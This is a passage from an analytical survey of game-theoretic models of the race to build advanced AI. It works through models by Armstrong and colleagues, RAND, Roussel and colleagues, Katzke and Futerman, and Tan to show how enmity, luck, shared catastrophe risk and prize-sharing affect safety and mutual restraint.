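Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a given number and do not relate it to a utility curve. The percentages below come from putting the enmities from the earlier worked example into the paper's formulas, for two teams and μ = 0.5, and do not appear in the paper itself.

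| Utility | Enmity | No information | Public information | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 0.91 | 73% | 82% | 83% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| γ = 2 | 0.09 | 0% | 17% | 69% |

Concave utility makes the race much safer with no information or public information, but hardly safer with private information. Even if enmity fell almost to zero, the risk with private information would stay above 67%.

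The reason is that a safe team cannot beat reckless rivals. In the private case, every team's safety is below its capability, so every score is above zero. A completely safe team scores at most −0.5, so it is certain to lose and its precautions protect no one, including itself. To have any chance of winning, a team must keep its safety below its capability, which is never more than 0.5. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of one third, which is why the risk is at least two thirds.

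Lower enmity also brings the scores closer together, which makes overtaking easier. Scores range from 0 to 0.04 with γ = 2, compared with 0 to 0.24 with linear utility, so a cut of 0.01 in safety raises a team's chance of winning by about 24 percentage points instead of 4. Winning matters only a tenth as much to a team with γ = 2, but each cut adds about six times as much to its chance of winning. At a given level of safety, its incentive to cut is therefore still more than half as strong as under linear utility.

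The table can also be read as showing the effect of a worse catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues do not make the conversion, but in their terms enmity is W/(1 + C), where W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), C values of 0.1, 1 and 10 give the three enmities in the table. The 2013 model therefore already covers a C above 1, which they present as a departure from it, because its scale measures losing relative to the whole distance between winning and disaster. Raising C a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, eliminates the risk with no information but only lowers it from 83% to 69% with private information.

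All these figures are for a race in which skill matters little. If μ is 2, the risk with private information is 30% with linear utility, 19% with logarithmic utility and 10% with γ = 2. With public information it is 39%, 23% and 4%, and with no information it is zero in every case.

The comparison between μ = 0.5 and μ = 2 also illustrates the paper's best-known finding, that information can be dangerous. Teams are always safest when they know nothing. Whether they are safer with private or public information depends on enmity and on μ. With private information, a disaster is likely only if every team is weak, since a strong team would win and be fairly careful. With public information, two strong teams take large risks whenever they are close in skill. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that two of them are close. Public information is therefore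 more dangerous than private information when skill matters a lot, unless enmity is very low.

More competitors usually raise the risk. With five logarithmic teams instead of two, at μ = 0.5, the risk rises to 80% with no information, 83% with public information and 86% with private information. Low enmity offers limited protection, because the risk with no information depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With γ = 2, five teams are completely safe, but ten run a risk of about 45%. When information is private and μ is high, however, an extra team lowers the risk by making a weak winner less likely. For logarithmic teams at μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%.

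### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. In their two-state race, a state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−D × lead)),

where the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, and D is the decisiveness of the race. (They write it as m.) If D is 0, the winner is random. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if D is 5, and 73% of the time if D is 10. As D grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the 2013 one.

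Luck makes states more careful, because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states have no information or private information, risk rises as the race becomes more decisive, meaning less dependent on luck, unless the risk is already zero. When information is public, they prove only that the risk is higher without luck than when luck alone determines the winner.

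The effect is easy to see when two states are evenly matched and know it. In the 2013 model they take no precautions at all, whatever their enmity. With luck, a small cut ε raises a state's chance of winning by Dε/4, each extra chance is worth es, and the cut costs ε/2, so s is 2/(De). If D is 10, that means a safety of 0.22 with linear utility, 0.40 with logarithmic utility and the maximum of 1 with γ = 2. (This case follows from their formula but is not in the paper.)

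Luck also removes the risk that persists in the private case. With γ = 2 and μ = 0.5, the risk was 69% without luck. If D is 10, which Emery-Xu and colleagues treat as high, complete safety on both sides is an equilibrium and the risk is zero. Even a state with a capability of 0 now wins about 14% of the time, so it has a reason to care whether its own AI is safe. If it cut safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. It would gain 0.0009 from that but lose 0.0014 from the added risk of disaster. This calculation is also not in the paper, but it shows how much the result in the last column of the table depends on the absence of luck.

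Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise the finding about dangerous information. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if D is above about 6, and is safer below that. With public information, states that are far apart can see this and compete less, while states that are close know that a small cut in safety will no longer settle the race. With private information, states cannot tell which situation they are in, so they are slower to become more careful as luck increases. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

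Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A country that wrongly thinks it is behind takes more risk, as in the model's private-information case. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public. It showed that the two countries were close and set off the space race. These examples fit the model, but they are weak evidence for its claims about safety, because the main danger of the missile race was war rather than an accident that would ruin both sides.

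The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a rise in decisiveness, and note that the project later went ahead with its first test despite Edward Teller's fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If AI developers likewise become surer of what it takes to build superintelligence, the race would depend less on luck, which would give them less reason to be careful.

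In the 2013 version of the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race is also more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause one, because overall safety then depends partly on the loser's precautions, and each side has less reason to take any. A state that expects to lose still lowers its chance of winning by taking precautions, but it gets only 1 − e from the safe outcome they help to bring about. If both sides' precautions count equally and there is no luck, the risk in the no-information column of the table rises from 73% to 85% with linear utility and from 50% to 62.5% with logarithmic utility, but stays at zero with γ = 2.

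### Sharing the prize

If enmity makes racers reckless, one remedy is to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a remedy to the 2013 model. Before the race ends, all the firms promise that the winner will donate a share t of its profits to good causes. Everyone values these donations to some extent, whoever wins, so the firms are competing for less. Enmity falls to

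e(1 − t)/(1 − ta),

where a is how bad it is for a firm that the money goes to charity instead of to itself, on the same scale as enmity. At 0, a donated dollar is as good as one it keeps. At 1, the donation is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two logarithmic firms know each other's capabilities, μ is 0.5 and a is 0.2. If they pledge half the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the risk of disaster from 67% to 45%. Each firm's expected utility rises from 0.25 to 0.42, although the winner gives away half of what it wins. A pledge of the whole prize would make the race completely safe and be worth 0.8 to each firm. (The formulas are from the windfall paper, but the example is not.)

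Firms gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. In this example, they would join a full pledge as long as a was below 0.75. They might therefore agree to donate everything even if they would rather a rival won than the money went to charity. With γ = 2, the limit on a would be only about 0.2, because the race is already fairly safe and firms have less to gain from the clause.

A clause can still attract the leader after the firms learn who is ahead. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the leader with logarithmic utility has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If a is 0.2, a pledge of 83% would let it be completely safe and raise its expected utility from 0.2 to 0.83. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, some pledge always benefits a leader that is not already completely safe if a is at most 0.5.

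This model treats the prize as if utility were linear in the amount given away. With concave utility, sharing costs the winner less and helps the loser more. Suppose the winner in the worked example hands 30 of its 100 directly to the loser, who then has 40. This is simpler than a windfall clause, and no published race model includes it with these utilities. The 2013 formulas for public information, with μ at 0.5, give these results:

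| Utility | Enmity before and after | Disaster risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.91 → 0.43 | 82% → 62% |
| Logarithmic | 0.50 → 0.13 | 67% → 24% |
| γ = 2 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 17% → 2% |

With private information and no luck, the same transfer would lower the risk for logarithmic racers only from 78% to 71%. No pledge short of the whole prize could bring the risk below 67%, because enmity would still be above zero. So the case for sharing the prize is much stronger if racers can see each other's progress or if luck plays a part.

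Enforcement is a harder problem. The windfall paper shows that firms seldom want to leave the clause during the race. But once a firm has won, it would be better off keeping the money, and it may by then be powerful enough to ignore a court. The paper acknowledges this danger and argues that the large gains from a clause give firms a strong reason to look for a binding commitment, but it does not model one.

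### One shot, identical teams

In all these versions, each team chooses its safety level once, whereas a real developer can slow down after an alarming test or drop its precautions when a rival pulls ahead. The teams can also make their AI completely safe by giving up a known amount of speed, which nobody yet knows how to do for superintelligence. If even the most careful developer faced some risk, the zeros in the table would be too low.

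The teams in the model differ in capability but have the same preferences and prospects. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state that fears disaster becomes less careful when it races against one that fears it less, so one state's lower fear of disaster can make both more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to mind disasters less than democracies do, by analogy with how the two treat casualties in war.

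Other models give the rivals unequal resources. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. Smaller subsidies often improve safety more when they go to the more productive developer. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only slightly more careful often makes the race more dangerous.

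Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model therefore leaves out an official who sincerely believes "Better dead than Red." A worse catastrophe would not give such an official more reason to be careful unless it became worse than losing.

Finally, no team in the model can decline to race. The closest thing to restraint is for every team to choose complete safety, but a team that does so alone will often lose to a less careful one. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most countries never started a nuclear weapons programme, and suggest that a model in which states choose how much to spend could explain why some stay out.

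## When the shared loss makes mutual restraint stable

In several later models, each side chooses between racing and restraint. These models show how large a shared loss must be to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable because neither side would gain by racing alone.

### Two countries and one shared cost

The simplest version comes from the American research organisation RAND. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with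 probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risks of misuse, war and loss of control.

The game is the same for both countries, so the table gives the payoffs for only one.

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stays at baseline** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

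If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the shared loss c is above zero but smaller than that. If c were zero, two accelerating countries would do as well as two patient ones.

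In the right-hand column, c appears in both cells because one accelerating country does as much damage as two. The best reply to a rival who accelerates is therefore to accelerate too, however large c is, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when mutual restraint is stable.

Treating c as the catastrophe probability q multiplied by the gap between winning and catastrophe makes the condition easier to compare with the earlier results. Dividing both sides by that gap gives q > (0.5 − x)e, where e is enmity. If x is 0.2, accelerating alone raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. For the three enmities from the worked example, q must then exceed about 27% with linear utility, 15% with logarithmic utility and 3% with γ = 2. Abraham and colleagues do not make this conversion, and the percentages in the next table are not theirs.

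This reading slightly overstates the loss from a catastrophe, because a country that would have lost the race anyway has less to lose. The table's second column of percentages corrects this by counting each country's loss as whatever it would otherwise have received. The last column also treats restraint as an agreement to share the benefits, under which each country might get the certain 50 of the worked example. In the RAND game, two patient countries still compete for the first-mover prize, and one of them loses.

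| Utility | c = q × gap | Catastrophe wipes out each side's payoff | The same, with a guaranteed 50 for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Logarithmic | 15% | 17% | 6% |
| γ = 2 | 3% | 3% | stable at any risk |

A country with logarithmic utility much prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or 10, so sharing cuts the catastrophe risk needed to make mutual restraint stable from 17% to 6%. With greater risk aversion (γ = 2) and sharing, neither country would accelerate alone even if AI were perfectly safe. A country with linear utility cares only about the average payoff, so it slightly prefers the gamble, which averages 55, to a guaranteed 50.

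The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same estimate of the risk. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters because restraint is stable only if both countries' estimates are above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 17% for two countries with logarithmic utility, and one puts the risk at 25% while the other puts it at 10%. The second would accelerate if the first held back, so the agreement fails even though the average estimate is above the threshold.

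*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that shared risk can make cooperation possible. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. But the conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

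### A threshold that ignores the loser

The rule is simpler if restraint means that nobody builds the technology at all. Papenhausen, a PhD student in philosophy, uses this assumption in an August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that races alone is certain to finish first. It gains an amount, *win*, if its AI stays under control, and loses an amount, *doom*, if it does not. Racing alone is therefore worth

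(1 − q) × win − q × doom.

This is above 0, the value of mutual restraint, as long as q is below

win / (win + doom).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a coordination game above it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers nine conservative and 99 plausible, because catastrophe means permanent loss of control and probably extinction.

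The crossover is the break-even risk of a racer who is certain to win, measured from the status quo instead of from catastrophe. For the worked example it is again 50.5% with linear utility, 15% with logarithmic utility and 1% with γ = 2. In the post's terms, catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good in the linear case, 5.6 times as bad in the logarithmic case and 98 times as bad with γ = 2. The post does not calculate these ratios. A racer who already has half the prize and whose utility has a γ of 2 would use a ratio of nearly 100, although it may look extreme.

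The formula compares only mutual restraint and racing alone. A side cannot lose in either case because its rival is not racing, so the formula does not include how bad losing would be. Papenhausen concludes that fear of the other side's victory, however great, cannot turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

That conclusion depends on what restraint involves. In the RAND game, a country at baseline pace loses half the time even if its rival also holds back, and it would lose less often by accelerating. So the worse defeat would be, the more tempting it is to accelerate. In the earlier worked example, restraint guaranteed a share and only racers could lose, so a worse defeat made racing less tempting. Bitter rivals should therefore find it easier to keep an agreement that stops the race or divides its results than one that only slows it.

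Even in Papenhausen's game, fear of losing affects how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 20%, twice the crossover. If losing is as bad as winning is good, which is the post's assumption, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure. (These two figures follow from the post's payoffs but are not in it.)

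One reader of the post objected that the gain from winning could be at least as large as the loss from catastrophe. A head of government or a chief executive might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If winning is twice as good as catastrophe is bad, the crossover rises to 67%. But the crossover would be much lower if restraint only postponed superintelligence, as in the earlier calculation with Bostrom's numbers.

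### Pausing while a rival races

In the RAND game, a country that holds back does nothing to reduce the danger from a rival who accelerates. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives it a little influence, because the chance of catastrophe depends on the safety of whichever state wins. Each state either pauses, with a safety level s of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. If s′ is the rival's safety level, a state's expected utility is

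P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where W is the winner's advantage and C the cost of catastrophe. The first bracket is the value of finishing first with the state's own AI, and the second is the value of living with the rival's.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−lead/σ)), where σ measures technological uncertainty. A σ of 0.1 makes the outcome as random as a decisiveness of 10 did in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Racing while the other state pauses is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability, which is exactly the amount of safety given up. With σ at 0.1, a state that races against an evenly matched state that pauses wins 82% of the time.

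The pausing state therefore still wins 18% of the time, and if both states pause, one of them still wins. A pause in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. This makes pausing alone look safer than it would be under a real moratorium, in which a state that stopped work could not win. It also makes a mutual pause look less attractive, because each state could still lose everything to the other.

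Two thresholds decide what a state does. If its rival pauses, it should pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × P − 1.

Here P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The next table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Roussel and colleagues present the thresholds as charts, so the numbers in the table are calculated from their formulas. The number in brackets after each C is the equivalent enmity, using e = W/(1 + C) as before. A state pauses if its enmity is no higher than that number.

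| Lead | State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | C ≥ 1.6 (e ≤ 0.39) | C ≥ 8.9 (e ≤ 0.10) |
| 0.1 | Leader | C ≥ 0.4 (e ≤ 0.72) | C ≥ 4.3 (e ≤ 0.19) |
| 0.1 | Laggard | C ≥ 2.8 (e ≤ 0.26) | C ≥ 13.4 (e ≤ 0.07) |
| 0.2 | Leader | any C | C ≥ 1.4 (e ≤ 0.43) |
| 0.2 | Laggard | C ≥ 3.6 (e ≤ 0.22) | C ≥ 16.4 (e ≤ 0.06) |

Between two evenly matched states, a mutual pause is stable if the loss from catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if the loss is at least 8.9 times the gain. A state that pauses alone cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival usually wins.

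Roussel and colleagues name four strategic "worlds" that result from these thresholds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is the coordination game. In Safe Harmony, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Evenly matched states are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. When one state has a lead of 0.2, they are in Subversion if C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

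The laggard is harder to restrain because, like the weak teams in the 2013 model, it seldom wins and so has less to lose from its own recklessness. Racing also raises a small chance of winning by a larger factor than a large one. A mutual pause is stable only when the loss from catastrophe reaches the laggard's threshold. With a lead of 0.1, that threshold is 2.8, while the leader's is 0.4.

In an even contest, the worked example's linear states (enmity 0.91) and logarithmic states (0.50) are both in Preemption, while its states with γ = 2 (0.09) are just inside Safe Harmony. With a lead of 0.1, a leader with γ = 2 still pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would race if the leader raced, but it pauses because it can count on the leader to pause.

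A mutual pause is easier for the logarithmic states to sustain when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning for the same 15% risk. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a mutual pause in an even contest is stable up to an enmity of 0.57, which is enough to move these states from Preemption to Trust.

The 15% is an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If it varies while σ stays at 0.1, a mutual pause between evenly matched states becomes stable at a risk of 45% with linear utility and 22% with logarithmic utility, and at any risk with γ = 2. In this model, a racer who takes more risk also goes faster, so the risk has to rise further than it would if speed were fixed. The corresponding thresholds were 33%, 17% and 3% in the RAND game when catastrophe wiped out each side's payoff, and 50.5%, 15% and 1% in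 Papenhausen's. The models differ in what counts as restraint and in who can win, but the curvature of utility affects the threshold more than the choice of model does.

Pausing against a racing rival would be much more attractive if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a possibility Papenhausen mentions in reply to a reader. Suppose any misaligned superintelligence is fatal, whoever builds it, and a second racer adds a second, independent risk. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does once q passes 11%. (The calculation is not in the post.) That is barely above the 10% crossover, so the racers face a coordination game only in the narrow range between the two. It therefore matters whether a losing project would still be dangerous, and most race models assume that it would not be.

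### How much trust restraint needs

Even when mutual restraint is stable, states may not reach it. Two states in a coordination game will still race if each expects the other to, and the case for restraint then depends on whether they can change those expectations.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic that the shared loss can make mutual restraint stable. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman argue from the same premises that racing is extremely dangerous. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. Rivals who saw it coming might attack the data centres before it was finished, risking a great-power war. Even if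 the owner avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power at home to end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

To succeed, a project would have to get past all three dangers. If each stopped it 30% of the time (an illustrative figure, not theirs), it would succeed only about a third of the time. The shared loss in this argument therefore includes more than misalignment, and q could be high even for someone who expects the AI to be controllable.

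Katzke and Futerman also assume "defensive realism", the theory that states seek survival rather than dominance. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a state that wants only to be safe is hardly better off winning the race than if nobody builds superintelligence. In Papenhausen's formula, *win* and the crossover are then both close to 0, so nearly any risk of catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake, or the wealth that superintelligence could bring, would have a higher crossover.

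Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did, but the text describes the game given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. They do not calculate this figure, but they conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

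In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it thought China was more than 90% likely to do so as well. The levels of trust required differ so much because the payoff of 2 in the first example makes racing alone about as bad as an 80% chance of ruin, whereas the chance in the second example is 10%. How reliable an agreement's verification must be therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, which the two sides of the debate disagree about.

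The RAND game shows how the required trust changes with risk and curvature. Let t be the probability that the rival holds back. If a catastrophe wipes out each side's payoff, restraint is better when

t > (1 − q)/q × (0.5 − x)e/(1 − e/2).

This formula is not in the RAND report. With x at 0.2, it gives the following minimum levels of trust.

| Utility | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
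| Linear | never enough | never enough | 75% |
| Logarithmic | never enough | 80% | 30% |
| γ = 2 | 26% | 11% | 4% |

Where the table shows "never enough", the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Just above the threshold, restraint is stable but fragile. If the risk is 20%, two countries with logarithmic utility each need to be 80% sure that the other will hold back, so a modest suspicion would restart the race. If the risk is 40%, they can tolerate a great deal of doubt.

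Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout the table, even in the corner where 4% trust is enough. If a rival is sure to accelerate, a country faces the same shared loss whether it races or holds back, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in Tan's model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a racing equilibrium also survives repeated play, even if safety research can advance almost as fast as AI itself. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that aligned incentives will produce cooperation only if the two countries can share information and check that each is keeping its word.

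### The breakout objection

Critics of an agreement reply that cheating would be too easy and too rewarding. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known version of this argument in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive. A state that broke a treaty could race ahead before the others could respond. He argues that the temptation to do this, and the fear that others will, would make any treaty "extremely unstable" in a close race.

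Aschenbrenner compares a ban on superintelligence with nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a state that secretly built more would have gained little, because the other could still retaliate. Total disarmament would have been less stable, since the first state to rebuild a small arsenal could have threatened everyone else. A ban on superintelligence looks more like total disarmament than like those treaties.

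Papenhausen quotes a commentator, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is possible because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them. In Ash's view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps it under control, the other state has nothing left to retaliate with. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only for those who put the risk of doom "well north of 50%".

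In these models, an easy breakout makes restraint harder but not impossible. In the RAND game, it means that x falls to 0, so a country that accelerates alone always wins. When the calculations above are extended to this case, the risk needed for stable restraint rises from 17% to 25% with logarithmic utility and from 3% to 5% with γ = 2. At a 40% risk, countries with logarithmic utility need 50% trust instead of 30%. Papenhausen's game already assumes that a lone racer always wins, and restraint is still stable above the crossover. Ash's 50% is the crossover for someone who thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good.

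In these games, the danger from a player's own AI deters it from cheating. Aschenbrenner's argument gives this danger too little weight. In the same chapter, he describes "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion and says the leader may need to stop for six months at a critical moment. A state running a secret crash programme could hardly stop for that long, so it would face those risks in full. The speed of the explosion creates both the prize for breaking out and the chance of ruin, and an argument for racing has to include both.

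But this deterrent works only if the potential cheat believes in the danger. A nuclear power can make its threat to retaliate credible by displaying its missiles. Nobody can demonstrate the danger of misalignment in the same way, and a government that trusts its engineers may estimate that q is well below the crossover when its rivals estimate that it is well above. A pause may also make the agreement less stable by giving researchers time to make AI safer. That would lower q, and once q drops below the crossover, each side is better off breaking the agreement. For logarithmic racers in Papenhausen's game, that happens while the risk of catastrophe is still 15%.

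Aschenbrenner's alternative is for democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years and spend part of it on safety. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support, though in a case their paper doesn't include. If the lead is 0.5, more than three times what racing adds to a state's capability, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard may still race, but it would win only about 3% of the time, which leaves an overall risk of catastrophe below half a percent. But the model starts with the lead already in place, so it leaves out the danger of racing to obtain it. It also leaves out the chance that the laggard would attack the leader's data centres, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

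Whether anyone could break out in secret depends on verification. A state will not accept inspections that reveal too many of its other secrets, so arms control works best for technologies that inspectors can tell apart from civilian ones and that are not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman, who take this idea from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, agree that it rules out arms control for AI in general. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that states would accept some loss of secrecy to avoid so great a danger.

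Vaynman and Volpe themselves are more doubtful. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and set common standards that make military AI systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. These standards would not by themselves stop anyone from building superintelligence. A ban on the largest projects avoids some of the difficulty because inspectors could watch a few huge sites instead of every use of AI. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, this advantage would shrink if developers learned to train superintelligence across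 many scattered sites or with much less computing power.

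## When the shared loss drops out of the decision

If a rival is going to release an unsafe AI anyway, a racer cannot escape the catastrophe by holding back. That is why mutual racing stayed an equilibrium in the RAND game however large the shared loss became. *The Suicide Region*, a paper by the finance academic David Tan first posted in December 2025, uses this point to explain why the United States and China were speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in disaster. Tan argues that a catastrophe falling equally on the leader and the follower cancels out when a player chooses between the two roles. A revised version of May 2026 develops this explanation further.

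### Leading or following

Two players are each able to deploy an AGI worth V. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability 1 − q the AI is safe, and the follower then receives a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. With probability q it is unsafe, and each player suffers a loss D. (D was the decisiveness of a race in an earlier model. From here on it is the cost of ruin.) The expected payoffs are:

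Leader: (1 − S)(1 − q)V − qD − I

Follower: S(1 − q)V − qD

The expected loss from catastrophe, qD, appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to see which role is better. Leading is better when V is above the "preemption threshold", I/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)), which does not contain D, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the choice. The probability of catastrophe still matters a little, because a disaster destroys the prize. If the follower gets nothing and I is 1, raising q from 20% to 60% doubles the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5.

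Tan compares this with two other thresholds. At the survival threshold, the leader's payoff is zero, the same as if nobody deployed. At the social threshold, the two players' payoffs add up to zero. The table uses I = 1, q = 20% and no share for the follower.

| Threshold | Formula | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival | (I + qD)/((1 − S)(1 − q)) | 26.25 | 51.25 |
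| Social | (I + 2qD)/(1 − q) | 51.25 | 101.25 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 10 and D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but the leader's payoff is 7 higher than the follower's, so a player who sees leading and following as the only options deploys.

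A worse catastrophe widens the region, from 25 to 50 in the table. The paper's proof of this gets the sign wrong because it subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. The survival threshold minus the preemption threshold grows by q/((1 − S)(1 − q)) for every unit added to D. The paper's condition for the region to exist also wrongly includes V. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct condition, that D must be above IS/((1 − 2S)q). If the follower gets nothing, any D above zero is enough.

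*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model too, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes from the suicide region that, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy, "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

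### Concave utility without a gamble

Tan's players are risk-neutral, so it is natural to ask whether concave utility would restrain them. On the earlier scale, where catastrophe has a utility of 0, leading is worth (1 − q)u(h) and following is worth (1 − q)u(l). Leading is better by

(1 − q)(u(h) − u(l)).

Concave utility shrinks this number. With the shares from the worked example and a 20% risk, the advantage of leading is 73% of the value of a safe win for a linear racer, 40% for a logarithmic one and 7% for one with γ = 2. But it never turns negative, because the leader always ends up with more than the follower. (The paper has no utility curve, and these figures are not in it.)

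Curvature normally makes people avoid gambles, but here the chance of ruin is the same in either role. The player is therefore choosing between 100 and 10, received only if the world survives. Deducting a deployment cost from the leader's prize changes little. If the cost is 20, the choice is between 80 and 10, and every racer takes the 80. A separate drawback, such as political trouble at home, could still deter a racer with γ = 2, because leading adds so little to that racer's utility.

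### Would the rival deploy anyway?

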